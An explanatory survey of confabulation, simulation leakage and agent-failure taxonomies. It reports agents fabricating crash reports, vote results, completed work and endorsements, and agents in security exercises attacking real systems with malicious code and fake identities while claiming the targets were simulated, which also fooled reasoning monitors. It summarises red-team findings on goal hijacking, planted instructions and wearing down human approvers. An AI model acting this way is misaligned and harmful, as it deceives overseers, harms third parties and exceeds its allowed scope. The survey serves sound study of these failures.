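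The experiment used 200 responses to trivia questions from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of the time. With reasoning on, it attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them (29% spontaneously and 37% when provoked), while its accuracy rose from 3% to 17%.

Reasoning mostly changed how readily the model answered, and the figures don't show that it made the model less truthful. With reasoning off, the model attempted about 31% of the questions and got 3% right, or roughly one attempt in ten. With reasoning on, it attempted far more questions and got about one attempt in six right.

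Results from one small model can't establish much beyond that. If the 200 generations were split evenly, the 66% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points from sampling alone. The model is far smaller than the ones people use as agents, and it answers few trivia questions correctly, so the result may not carry over to a model that answers most of them correctly. Some of the six categories also contain only a few of the fifty hand-labelled examples. The clinical labels fit loosely too, because every answer in the experiment followed a direct question, whereas spontaneous confabulation in patients occurs without one. "Elaborate" and "brief" would describe the two groups more accurately.

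### Fabrication under conflicting constraints

In the cases so far, the model lacked an answer, but *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes false statements that appear when a model's instructions leave it no acceptable honest reply. The research began with a test of a banking agent that ran on GPT-4o. A user threatened that the connection would "die" unless the agent handed over information. The agent then produced three messages that looked like Python crash reports, with memory addresses, although no such errors had occurred. When the user turned to the normal login procedure, the agent carried on as usual.

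In a controlled study of this, Rodríguez and colleagues told an agent to help with a request, such as viewing a bill, while its workflow blocked the step that would fulfil it. A second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. At each successive level, the experimenters removed more of the agent's honest alternatives to fabrication. At the lowest levels, the agent could reveal data in its instructions, drop its persona or send the customer elsewhere. It did all of these and fabricated nothing in 360 turns. After the experimenters removed the data and penalised breaks in character, the agent began to invent causes for the problem. In one case it blamed a slow "hand-off" to a billing module, although its instructions mentioned no such module. It fabricated in six of eight 60-turn sessions at two of the higher levels.

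They also tried to undo it by inserting the customer's correct balance and next payment into the conversation.

| Pressure level | Fabricated turns before the correct data arrived | What the agent did with the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | Used it |
| 5 | 1 | Acknowledged it but kept blaming the system |
| 5 | 3 | Ignored it |
| 5 | 6 | Ignored it |
| 7 | 2 | Ignored it |
| 7 | 5 | Ignored it |

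Rodríguez and colleagues call this a "point of no return" and argue that it separates the behaviour from ordinary hallucination, which correct information should fix. They also point out that each falsehood shifted blame from the agent to an outside system.

The evidence for a threshold is weak. Each row is a single trial with a single model that is now old. At level 5, the data came later in the conversation when there had been more fabrication, so the length of the conversation could also explain the pattern. At level 7, the instructions forbade the agent to retract earlier claims and included examples of excuses, so an agent that ignored the correct balance was partly following instructions. The lower levels also allowed the agent to offer "plausible explanations", which weakens the claim that fabrication at level 5 was spontaneous.

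The count of zero below level 5 also depends on the definition of confabulation. At level 4, the agent cited "audit restrictions" that were not in its instructions, which Rodríguez and colleagues treat as a borderline case.

The study shows that a model can confabulate without any gap in its knowledge of the world. The agent could have said it was unable to help. A company that forbids its agent from breaking character, explaining its rules or redirecting customers may accidentally create the same conflict whenever its database is down.

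### When the model acts on it

Neurologists have a separate term, "behaviourally spontaneous confabulation", for confabulation in which patients act on their false memories. A language model with tools can confabulate about what a tool returned, what the model itself has done, or what somebody else said. In each case, the false statement enters the record that the model and anyone working with it use.

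The fake crash reports are the clearest example of an invented tool result. In a milder version from the later experiments, the agent saw fragments of error messages on a simulated screen and filled them in with an invented 30-second timeout and retry mechanism. A person reading either would take it for the machine's own output, which gives it an authority that a wrong trivia answer lacks.

Cases from less scripted work come from the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. The agents are built on several companies' models, and each has its own computer and internet access. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* collects false statements by agents that ran on models from 2025.

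OpenAI's o3 had taken the lead in organising an event, and human viewers got the agents to hold a public vote on whether it should stay. When asked for the result, o3 invented one in its own favour, though it could have checked the votes with a single tool call. Claude Sonnet 3.7 checked and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3.

Models in the collection often claim to have done work they have not done. Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up landing pages on Instagram and Google for its online shop, until a fan wrote to say that none of this existed. It also announced that it had a working controller for wheeled robots, though it had run no tests and had no robot to try it on. Similar false reports of success appear in benchmark runs.

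False reports to other agents spread further. Claude Opus 4.1 had built a tool that screens people for benefits, and the Claude agents promoted it to charities. One charity, Heifer International, replied and declined twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the others that Heifer had declined it but also "validated" it. The agents repeated and embellished this in dozens of emails. According to one email, Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, but o3 had actually run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1, which had received a rejection from Heifer and understood it correctly, ended up writing that Heifer had "validated" the tool and was now "deploying globally".

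A second campaign makes it doubtful that Sonnet 4.5's report caused everything that followed. The same agents promoted a puzzle game to journalists, this time without a misleading report at the start. Most began accurately but departed from the facts after five to ten emails. Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers used the game as a warm-up, and Sonnet 3.7 supplied testimonials from users who did not exist. False reports from colleagues may still speed up confabulation.

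Another confabulation limited the damage. The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, but they had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone.

Tekofsky found that o3, unlike the other agents, often invented placeholder data and later treated it as real, a pattern with no close equivalent in a single chat reply. When o3 got stuck creating a Twitter account, it proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. The agents' memories are compressed over time, and a note that a detail is fictional can disappear while the detail survives. The original entry became false only when that note was lost, so the fault lies partly in how the harness manages memory.

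These cases show what can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does, because Tekofsky chose striking examples and the agents did different amounts of the risky work. Gemini 2.5 Pro's emails were truthful, but it sent only seven. GPT-5 also sent seven, and its emails included made-up endorsements.

The cases also don't settle whether any agent was lying. Tekofsky found no agent that wrote in its reasoning that it intended to deceive and then did deceive. Opus 4.1's notes contained both the rejection and the claim of "social proof", with no sign that it had noticed the conflict. That looks more like a failure to compare the two statements than a plan to deceive, although the written reasoning may be incomplete.

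Confabulation by agents is in one respect easier to catch than confabulation in chat, because checking whether an email went out requires only the log, while checking a trivia answer requires knowledge of the world. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest using a second model to compare an agent's claims with the state of the system, though they haven't tested it. Such a check would have caught o3's tally and Sonnet 3.7's landing pages. It would have caught the Heifer claim only by tracing it back to the original reply, because every later agent had read the false version somewhere.

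### Should the word stay?

In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue that the terms "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshitting" are all misleading. A metaphor explains something unfamiliar by mapping it onto something people understand better, and Pantsar and Fabry think "confabulation" fails at this in two ways.

Their first complaint is that researchers don't agree on what human confabulation is. Some definitions concern memory, while others concern language or the lack of evidence for a belief. Their second complaint is that people and chatbots are too different. The definition based on memory, for example, describes people who seem to remember episodes from their own lives, and a chatbot has no such episodes. They add that confabulation helps people make sense of themselves and their experiences, and they see no evidence that it does this for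 chatbots.

Pantsar and Fabry also reject the reply that this is only a matter of words, because some users will take the metaphor literally and start to treat a program as something with beliefs and feelings. Everyday meanings don't justify the metaphor either, since they vary between people and cultures. Pantsar and Fabry prefer "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". The later version of their paper, in the journal *Synthese*, names only hallucinating and bullshitting as the most popular metaphors.

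Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (2023) separately objects that "confabulation", though more apt than "hallucination", also wrongly suggests a malfunction. A language model produces a false sentence by the same process as a true one, and NIST likewise calls confabulation a natural result of how these models work.

Some defenders of the term think the comparison between models and patients is informative. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a "structural analog" between the two, since both can give plausible explanations that have no connection to the actual causes. An agent that explains a system failure that never happened fits this description. *Confabulation* (2024) goes further and treats confabulation as a drive to turn incomplete information into a coherent story. On this view, confabulation can be useful in communication,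 which makes the word an odd name for a failure mode.

A better reason to use the word "confabulation" than the comparison with patients is that it describes a statement made without support, whereas "wrong" means only that the statement is false. If Heifer had happened to adopt the tool that week, Haiku 4.5's email would have been true but still a confabulation. Unlike "lie", the word also leaves intent open, and the evidence in the AI Village cases doesn't establish intent.

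"Unsupported claim" would describe the same error without borrowing a term from neurology, and Pantsar and Fabry could fairly ask why nobody uses it. The main reason is that "confabulation" is already established in NIST's profile and a growing technical literature. Their complaint that the word's meaning varies also applies to AI research, where some papers classify an error as confabulation and others explicitly exclude it.

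## What is simulation leakage, in conversation and in action?

Simulation leakage is a working label for errors in which a model confuses what belongs to an imagined or test scenario with what belongs to the real world. The label has no settled definition, and researchers mostly use narrower terms for some of these errors, such as "knowledge leakage" and "competence leakage". In a small example from the AI Village, o3 invented placeholder data and later treated it as real.

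Simulation leakage can happen in two directions. A model can use knowledge that its character shouldn't have, as when a model playing a seven-year-old does algebra. It can also treat a real situation as fictional, as when an agent attacks a company's computers because it mistakes them for part of an exercise.

### Language models as simulators

Both errors are easier to understand if we think of a language model as a simulator of characters who produce text, a view that the pseudonymous writer janus popularised in a 2022 essay. In training, a model learns to predict how a text continues, and the texts come from doctors, children, liars, novelists and computers printing error messages. To predict well, it has to infer what kind of source produced the text and what that source would write next. On this view, the helpful assistant in a chat system is another such character, which later training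 made the default.

A character may know much less than the model that plays it. A model playing a child who can't subtract has no separate, smaller store of knowledge for the child, so it has to produce the child's mistakes while everything it learned about subtraction remains available to it.

The model also has to infer its situation almost entirely from text. Someone in a fire drill can look for smoke, but an agent has only its instructions and the results of its tool calls. Security exercises imitate real networks, so output from a real server can look like output from an exercise. Once the transcript includes the statement "this is an exercise", the most natural continuation is to keep treating the situation as one.

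This explains how the errors can happen, but not how often they do. It also leaves out the training that rewards models for finishing tasks, which may matter more for agents.

### Knowledge that a character should not have

Some researchers use language models as simulated survey respondents, with one model playing a thousand people. If a respondent is meant to be unfamiliar with a product, the model's information about that product should not affect the rating the respondent gives. It is hard to check whether it did, because there is no correct rating to compare against.

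*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) got around this by pairing each obscure real product with an invented one that had a similar name. For example, psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, was paired with "Psyllyer humb". The prompt described a person who knew little about the subject and stated that this person had never heard of the product. A model that could simulate this ignorance should rate the two products about the same.

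On a seven-point scale, real items with a good record scored an average of 0.32 points higher than their twins across 88 pairs and five models. All five models showed the gap, from 0.19 to 0.41 points. But when Lee and colleagues asked the simulated people whether they knew a real item, in 96 questions to each of two models, none claimed to, so their answers alone would have suggested that nothing had leaked.

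Items with a bad record help to show what leaks. Hazardous household chemicals scored 0.57 points lower than their twins, as if the respondent knew about the hazard. Brands with a bad record scored 0.63 points *higher* than theirs, as if a familiar name were reassuring whatever the facts. Lee and colleagues separate the two effects by assuming that familiarity raises good and bad items equally, while the facts push them apart equally:

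familiarity = (gap for good items + gap for bad items) / 2

facts = (gap for good items − gap for bad items) / 2

For household chemicals, the gaps of 0.285 and −0.565 give −0.14 for familiarity and 0.43 for facts. For brands, the gaps of 0.505 and 0.631 give 0.57 for familiarity and −0.06 for facts. The gap for bad items averages only 0.08 across all six subject areas, so anyone who looked only at that average would miss both effects.

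A gap of 0.32 is small, about a twentieth of the scale's range, and some of it may not be leaked knowledge. A real person who had never heard of psyllium husk might still trust it more than "Psyllyer humb", and the study had no human respondents for comparison. The invented names also carried hints, since models playing no character rated the twins of good items 0.79 points above the twins of bad ones.

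The problem could also distort tests of agents. Developers often test a customer-service agent against a simulated customer. Lee and colleagues did not measure this distortion, but they point out that if the simulated customer draws on hidden account data or the correct solution, it will be unusually cooperative and the agent will score too well.

Leakage is more obvious in simulated schoolchildren. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studies simulated pupils that teachers use for practice. Each pupil has a profile listing what it knows and what it gets wrong. Suppose the profile says that the pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, so that it gets 35 for 52 − 27. If the simulated pupil answers 25, the model has shown knowledge or reasoning beyond the profile, which is competence leakage. A fact-checker would pass this answer because it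 is correct, and it is a failure only because it doesn't fit the role.

The study examined 3,339 pupil utterances from 130 transcripts. Knowledge beyond the profile accounted for 37% of violations in an addition lesson, 67% in a subtraction lesson and 55% in a science lesson. In another 8% to 12%, the pupil noticed its own misconception or learned from the lesson when it was supposed to do neither. These figures are shares of violations, not rates of breaking character, because Xu and colleagues used only transcripts in which human annotators had already found a violation.

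They then recreated the moments at which pupils had leaked. When GPT-5.3-chat, the model behind those pupils, saw only the teacher's last question, it violated the profile again in 62% of subtraction trials and 22% of science trials. With the earlier conversation included in its instructions, the rates rose to 90% and 47%. Some of that rise probably comes from how the cases were selected, since the same model had already failed after those very conversations. In a fairer comparison, where the model generated its own side of the conversation afresh, the rates were 70% and 33%. A longer conversation therefore seems to make violations more likely, but by less than the 90% and 47% rates suggest. GPT-5.5 leaked somewhat more often in conversations with high reasoning effort than with none.

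### When the present looks like fiction

Chat systems can also mistake reality for fiction. In February 2026, a user asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro who led the Department of War. The model answered correctly, but its visible reasoning treated search results dated 2026 as probable satire or an alternate reality. In response to a question about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, its reasoning raised the possibility that the date was a fictional setting and included a plan to present a forecast as news.

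This probably happens because a model's training data stop at some date, and later news can look implausible. In this user's experience, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer anyway, so the mistake mostly wasted time. An agent that made the same mistake might act on it before anyone noticed.

### Test agents on real systems

In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent has to find a hidden piece of data, the "flag", in a simulated computer network. The assigned task requires breaking into computers, so an agent that mistakes a real computer for part of the exercise will probably attack it.

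Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents of this kind, three of which the company had disclosed on July 30. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in late July, but it had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and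 UK AISI found no resulting harm.

| Agent | Real target | How the agent described the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A third party's computer | Part of the exercise, though not simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal Anthropic research model | Outside systems near its assigned target on the network | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
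| Claude Mythos 5, in Anthropic's test | A public software library, and later a security firm's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| Claude Mythos 5, in UK AISI's test | A public software project and its maintainer | The maintainer was a "persona" in the exercise |

An agent has to judge both whether a system is real and whether it belongs to the exercise. Opus 4.7 correctly judged that the system was real but wrongly treated it as part of the exercise. The working definition of simulation leakage covers both mistakes, because in each case the agent applied the rules of an exercise to something outside it.

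A single label can also hide differences in the circumstances. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to grouping these incidents with others in which agents broke out of containment. In Martin's view, the failure they shared was that nobody was monitoring the tests. The design of UK AISI's test also contributed, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its scope. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

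### Did the agents believe it?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that the real systems they attacked were simulated. It revised that view in September, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. There are at least three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

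- **Sincere misbelief:** the model weighs the evidence and gets it wrong. Better evidence should change both what it says and what it does, and its mistakes should not all favour the same conclusion.
- **Convenient rationalisation:** the model reaches whichever conclusion lets it continue. Its mistakes should nearly all favour "simulated", and it should judge the same evidence more accurately when its task does not depend on the answer.
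- **Indifference:** the model would act the same way whether or not the target was real. Better evidence should change what it says but not what it does, and it should often attack without raising the question.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas for UK AISI by replaying the incident. On long tasks, the harness periodically replaces the record of an agent's work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another model simulated the results of its tool calls so that nothing reached the outside world. In separate runs, they stopped the model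 and asked it about the maintainer and the scope of its task.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task instead of answering questions, it attacked as often as before. With all 16 statements, it attacked in every run. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section telling it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

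This is strong evidence that sincere misbelief isn't the whole explanation. An agent that attacked only because it thought the maintainer was fictional should have stopped when it learned otherwise. Instead, prohibiting the attack worked far better than telling the agent that the maintainer was real.

However, the answers and the attacks came from different runs. A direct question prompts a model to reason about whether the target is real, while an agent working on a task may never do so. Among the models that attacked, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs included explicit reasoning about real-world harm, which fits indifference or at least inattention. The replay was also a simulation, so a model that judged its surroundings to be simulated was correct, even if its reasons were poor.

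Mythos 5 often gave very poor reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the software project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers also keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument. Every example they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, as would be expected if the model were rationalising. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so they are unlikely to be due to a lack of ability.

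### Evidence from the original runs

Anthropic ran similar experiments on the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the public software library. It showed fresh copies of the model each tool result by itself and asked whether the result came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs that the system was real in about 1% of its actions, described the results as simulated in 72%, and did not address whether they were real in the rest.

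Some of that difference is reasonable. The prompt had told the model, but not the fresh copies, that it had no internet access, which gave it good reason to doubt signs of a real connection. The change over time is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published, it almost never did. After the harness later condensed the record, the figure rose back to about 40%. The model's answers seem to have been influenced by its own earlier work as well as the evidence.

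In another test, stronger signs of a real connection raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from 11% to 88%, but it took the unsanctioned actions about 45% of the time either way. Indifference predicts this result, but not the model's behavior when a line in a tool result stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet. In those replays, it never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do so.

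A plain statement of fact may have worked here and failed in UK AISI's replay partly because of its position. Anthropic also inserted reminders about the scope of the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time after three more turns of its own work. UK AISI's statements were in a summary, followed by as many as 50 turns, so their influence may have faded in the same way. Comparing the same sentence in each position would test this.

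The other two models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Opus 4.7 already thought its target was real, so a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference: the model acted against the target in 69% of replays without the record and 67% with it. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were read-only. An explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had evidently assumed it had permission without checking, but it mostly complied when access was refused.

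The internal research model comes closest to sincere misbelief. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, reached the wrong conclusion, and stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. But its reading of the evidence was biased. It labelled 31% of what it found as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy labelled 66% that way. Stopping was also partly luck, since only 5.5% of replays from that point ended the attack within ten actions. In replays started around the point where its assigned target had gone down, the model always abandoned the broken task if the instructions let it do so without penalty, so the pressure to finish may have contributed to the false belief.

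No single explanation covers all of these agents. A mixture of rationalisation and indifference fits Mythos 5 best. In a taxonomy of causes, the incidents would belong in at least two categories, even though every agent treated a real system as part of an exercise.

A false belief in an agent's written reasoning can also mislead the system meant to catch it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. The monitors caught the other incidents they were tested on but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

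### Testing for the error inside a simulation

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether other models behave this way by putting eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or fewer.

The low rates may not mean that those models would be safer on a real network. Newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended), and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have better judgement about outside targets, or may only be better at recognising the test.

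GPT-6 Astra's high rate is ambiguous for the opposite reason. In 89% of runs, its reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated. An agent that attacks a target it correctly recognises as fictional harms nobody, although GPT-6 Astra still exceeded its assigned scope. It might behave differently on a real network, or it might call that network fabricated too. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment regardless, partly because some models say they are in a simulation even when deployed.

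## How are the failures of agents classified?

One recorded run is a good test case for classifications of agent failure. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the chat and used them to rename its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and its account still had the wrong name, according to Wang, Wen and colleagues.

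Researchers have used at least four approaches to build classifications that could cover this run. Some researchers label symptoms in the records of runs, and others work out in advance how a system could be attacked or go wrong. A third group reads records without preset categories, and a fourth locates each failure in the workflow and assigns responsibility for it. Each approach leads to a different label for the renamed account and a different repair.

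### Symptoms in the record

Later researchers most often compare their own schemes with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it from systems in which several language models take different roles and talk to one another, such as ChatDev, where the models play the staff of a software company. Expert annotators developed the categories by reading traces, and a language model then labelled a larger set of 1,642 traces from seven systems.

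| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent redoes completed work | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out and the agent reverts to an earlier state | 2.8% |
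| | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent continues when it should stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds despite unclear information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The work moves away from the goal | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something important | Under 1% |
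| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what another told it | 1.9% |
| | Mismatch between reasoning and action | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The run ends before the task is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check passes something that is wrong | 9.1% |

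These are shares of all labels, not failure rates.

The modes describe symptoms, but the group names imply causes. Repeating a finished step, for example, is classified as a "system design" failure, although a weak model could do the same in a well-designed system. Cemri and colleagues defend the emphasis on design partly with experiments on ChatDev. Changing the system's role descriptions and checks raised its success rate with the same underlying model, but many tasks still failed.

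MAST's creators also left out failures that they attributed to the limits of the base model, such as hallucination. That is reasonable for a study of how agents work together, but it means that MAST can't show whether confabulation becomes rarer as systems become more autonomous. If one agent invents a fact and another accepts it, the run may be labeled "incorrect verification", with no label for the invention.

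A symptom can also appear in a run that succeeds. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and compared their failed and successful runs. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. In dependable-computing terms, incorrect verification is often an error that never becomes a failure. Labeling only failed runs therefore doesn't show which symptoms contributed to failure.

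Some failure modes depend on how the system is put together. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that keep private records and may act for different people. It argues that three of MAST's modes (loss of conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition) have no counterpart among such agents because they presuppose a shared process. Those three modes make up about a fifth of the labels in MAST's data. The claim seems too strong for step repetition, since an agent working alone can redo its own work. But other modes in the newer scheme do require separate agents, such as when an agent has a useful capability that no other agent discovers.

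### Threats to the design

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, based its taxonomy on what could go wrong. For *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team catalogued failures from its own tests, had other groups in the company vet the list, and interviewed outside developers. The taxonomy covers both existing systems and ones that had not yet been built.

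*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, classifies 27 failure modes by whether they affect security or safety and whether they are novel or existing. Security failures compromise the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, while safety failures typically harm users or society. The 10 novel modes are unique to agents, and the 17 existing modes also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

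Hallucination and misinterpretation of instructions are both on the existing list. In the whitepaper's example of hallucination, an agent running a laboratory experiment invents a melting point that is too high and damages the equipment. In its example of misinterpretation, a user discussing one record in a database says "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. The whitepaper attributes the added risk in both cases to people trusting agents more and letting them decide more, which gives the same mistake a larger impact. This claim rests on expert judgement rather than measurement.

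The line between novel and existing failures is less firm than it looks in the grid. In another example, an agent must add entries to a database that is running out of space, so it deletes all the old entries to make room. Bryan and colleagues list this as novel, under "prioritization leading to user safety issues". But both database agents destroyed data that the user wanted to keep. The earlier agent misread a sentence and this one misjudged which goal mattered more, and a chat system could make either mistake when giving advice.

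In June 2026 the team revised the taxonomy after a year of attacking deployed agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the first version as "largely forward-looking" and says that the new evidence confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others. It adds seven modes:

- **Supply chain compromise:** a plugin or tool description from an outside registry carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
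- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal.
- **Trust escalation between agents:** a compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions, and the coordinating agent believes it.
- **Visual attack:** an image or screen element carries instructions that a person would not notice.
- **Session context contamination:** an attacker plants information early in a session that biases later steps.
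- **Abuse of plugin protocols:** an attacker exploits the standards that connect models to tools.
- **Disclosure of capabilities or architecture:** the agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it asks for approval.

Some of these additions reflect new agent capabilities, such as viewing a screen, which exposes an agent to visual attacks. Goal hijacking, however, was already covered in the first version under a broader category, agent compromise, and the team decided to separate the two. The list of modes is therefore longer partly because failures are now classified more finely.

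Disclosure is the clearest case of an old failure that takes a new form in agents. When a chat system reveals its hidden instructions, Microsoft considers the damage mostly reputational. An agent that reveals the same information may show an attacker which tools to exploit. Many of the red team's most harmful attacks began this way, often with just a direct question.

The team exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. It wore users down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. A person who approves everything provides little oversight, so an agent can have more autonomy in use than its designer chose. The update describes how common each attack was only in words, such as "very high frequency". Even with numbers, a red team's results would depend on which attacks it tried and would provide little information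 about accidents.

### Reading runs without categories

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, started without predefined categories. The study covers 900 traces, with 30 runs for each of three models on each of ten office-style tasks, such as creating folders, analysing spreadsheets and querying a database. Roig read every trace, noted patterns as they appeared and checked whether they recurred in the other models. This process produced four failure archetypes.

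**Acting without grounding.** When asked to query a database, IBM's Granite 4 Small would guess the name of a table, even though it had a tool that listed the tables. It succeeded in 13 of 30 runs on one such task, and in all 30 on an easier version that told it to use that tool first.

**Over-helpfulness.** Some questions were about a company that was not in the database. DeepSeek V3.1 correctly found that the company was missing, then picked one with a similar name and reported that company's figures. It often mentioned the substitution in its reasoning, but the output file contained only the wrong number.

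One type of failure is distraction by irrelevant data. In one task that included unneeded database tables, the models multiplied a product's price by the order amount, although the order amount was already the revenue.

Models showed **fragile execution** when they produced malformed tool calls or got stuck repeating text. In one run, Granite left out a closing bracket, received an error message, and failed to fix the problem in 19 further attempts.

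Close reading can reveal a pattern that nobody had thought to look for, but the archetypes don't all classify the same thing. "Over-helpfulness" is a cause, which Roig infers from how developers train models to be helpful, while "acting without grounding" describes what happened. The name of the last archetype, fragile execution "under load", suggests that load triggers the failure, but on one spreadsheet task Llama 4 Maverick fell into loops in 14 of its 28 failed runs, and Roig found no clear trigger for them.

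Roig tested the suggested repair for over-helpfulness by comparing the original task with a version that told DeepSeek to inspect the database first and to answer 0 if the company was missing. Success rose from 53% to 87.5%, but the new wording added both instructions at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The second instruction also gave the model the correct answer for missing data. A person given the original question might have wondered whether to answer zero, leave a blank or ask, so the task's ambiguity may explain part of the failure.

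Comparing the models gives some early evidence that a stronger model can eliminate one type of failure while hardly reducing another. Across the whole benchmark, DeepSeek scored 92%, Maverick 75% and Granite 59%. On one spreadsheet task, Granite tried to estimate the totals by reading the file and failed all 30 times, whereas DeepSeek wrote a program and succeeded all 30 times. But with the irrelevant tables, DeepSeek succeeded in 20 runs and the other two in 19 each. These 2025 models ran without extended reasoning, and newer ones may handle such tables easily.

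### Location and responsibility

All of these schemes can give the same label to failures that need different repairs. For example, an agent's tool call may fail because the agent invented an argument, because the service was down, or because the service returned garbled data that the agent didn't check. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) separates these cases by recording four things about each failure.

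- **Source:** agentic if the agent's avoidable behaviour caused the failure, non-agentic if outside conditions did, and mixed if both contributed or the evidence can't settle it.
- **Type:** one of 65 mechanisms in 16 families, such as "tool misuse" or "external API/tool failure".
- **Stage:** the model and its training, interpreting the goal, planning, carrying out the work, or writing the final answer.
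- **Capability:** perception, learning (which includes memory), reasoning, actuation (carrying out concrete actions), self-regulation, or interaction with people and other agents.

The stages and capabilities form a grid of 30 cells. All three versions of the failed call belong in the cell for actuation while carrying out the work, but they have different sources and require different repairs.

To classify failures consistently, annotators record the stage where the defect entered if the evidence shows it, and otherwise the first point where it became visible. Choosing a bad tool in a plan is a planning failure, while choosing a good tool but giving it malformed arguments is an execution failure. Annotators classify a wrong decision as a reasoning failure and a badly formed command as an actuation failure. If an agent keeps retrying without using the error message, they classify it as a self-regulation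 failure.

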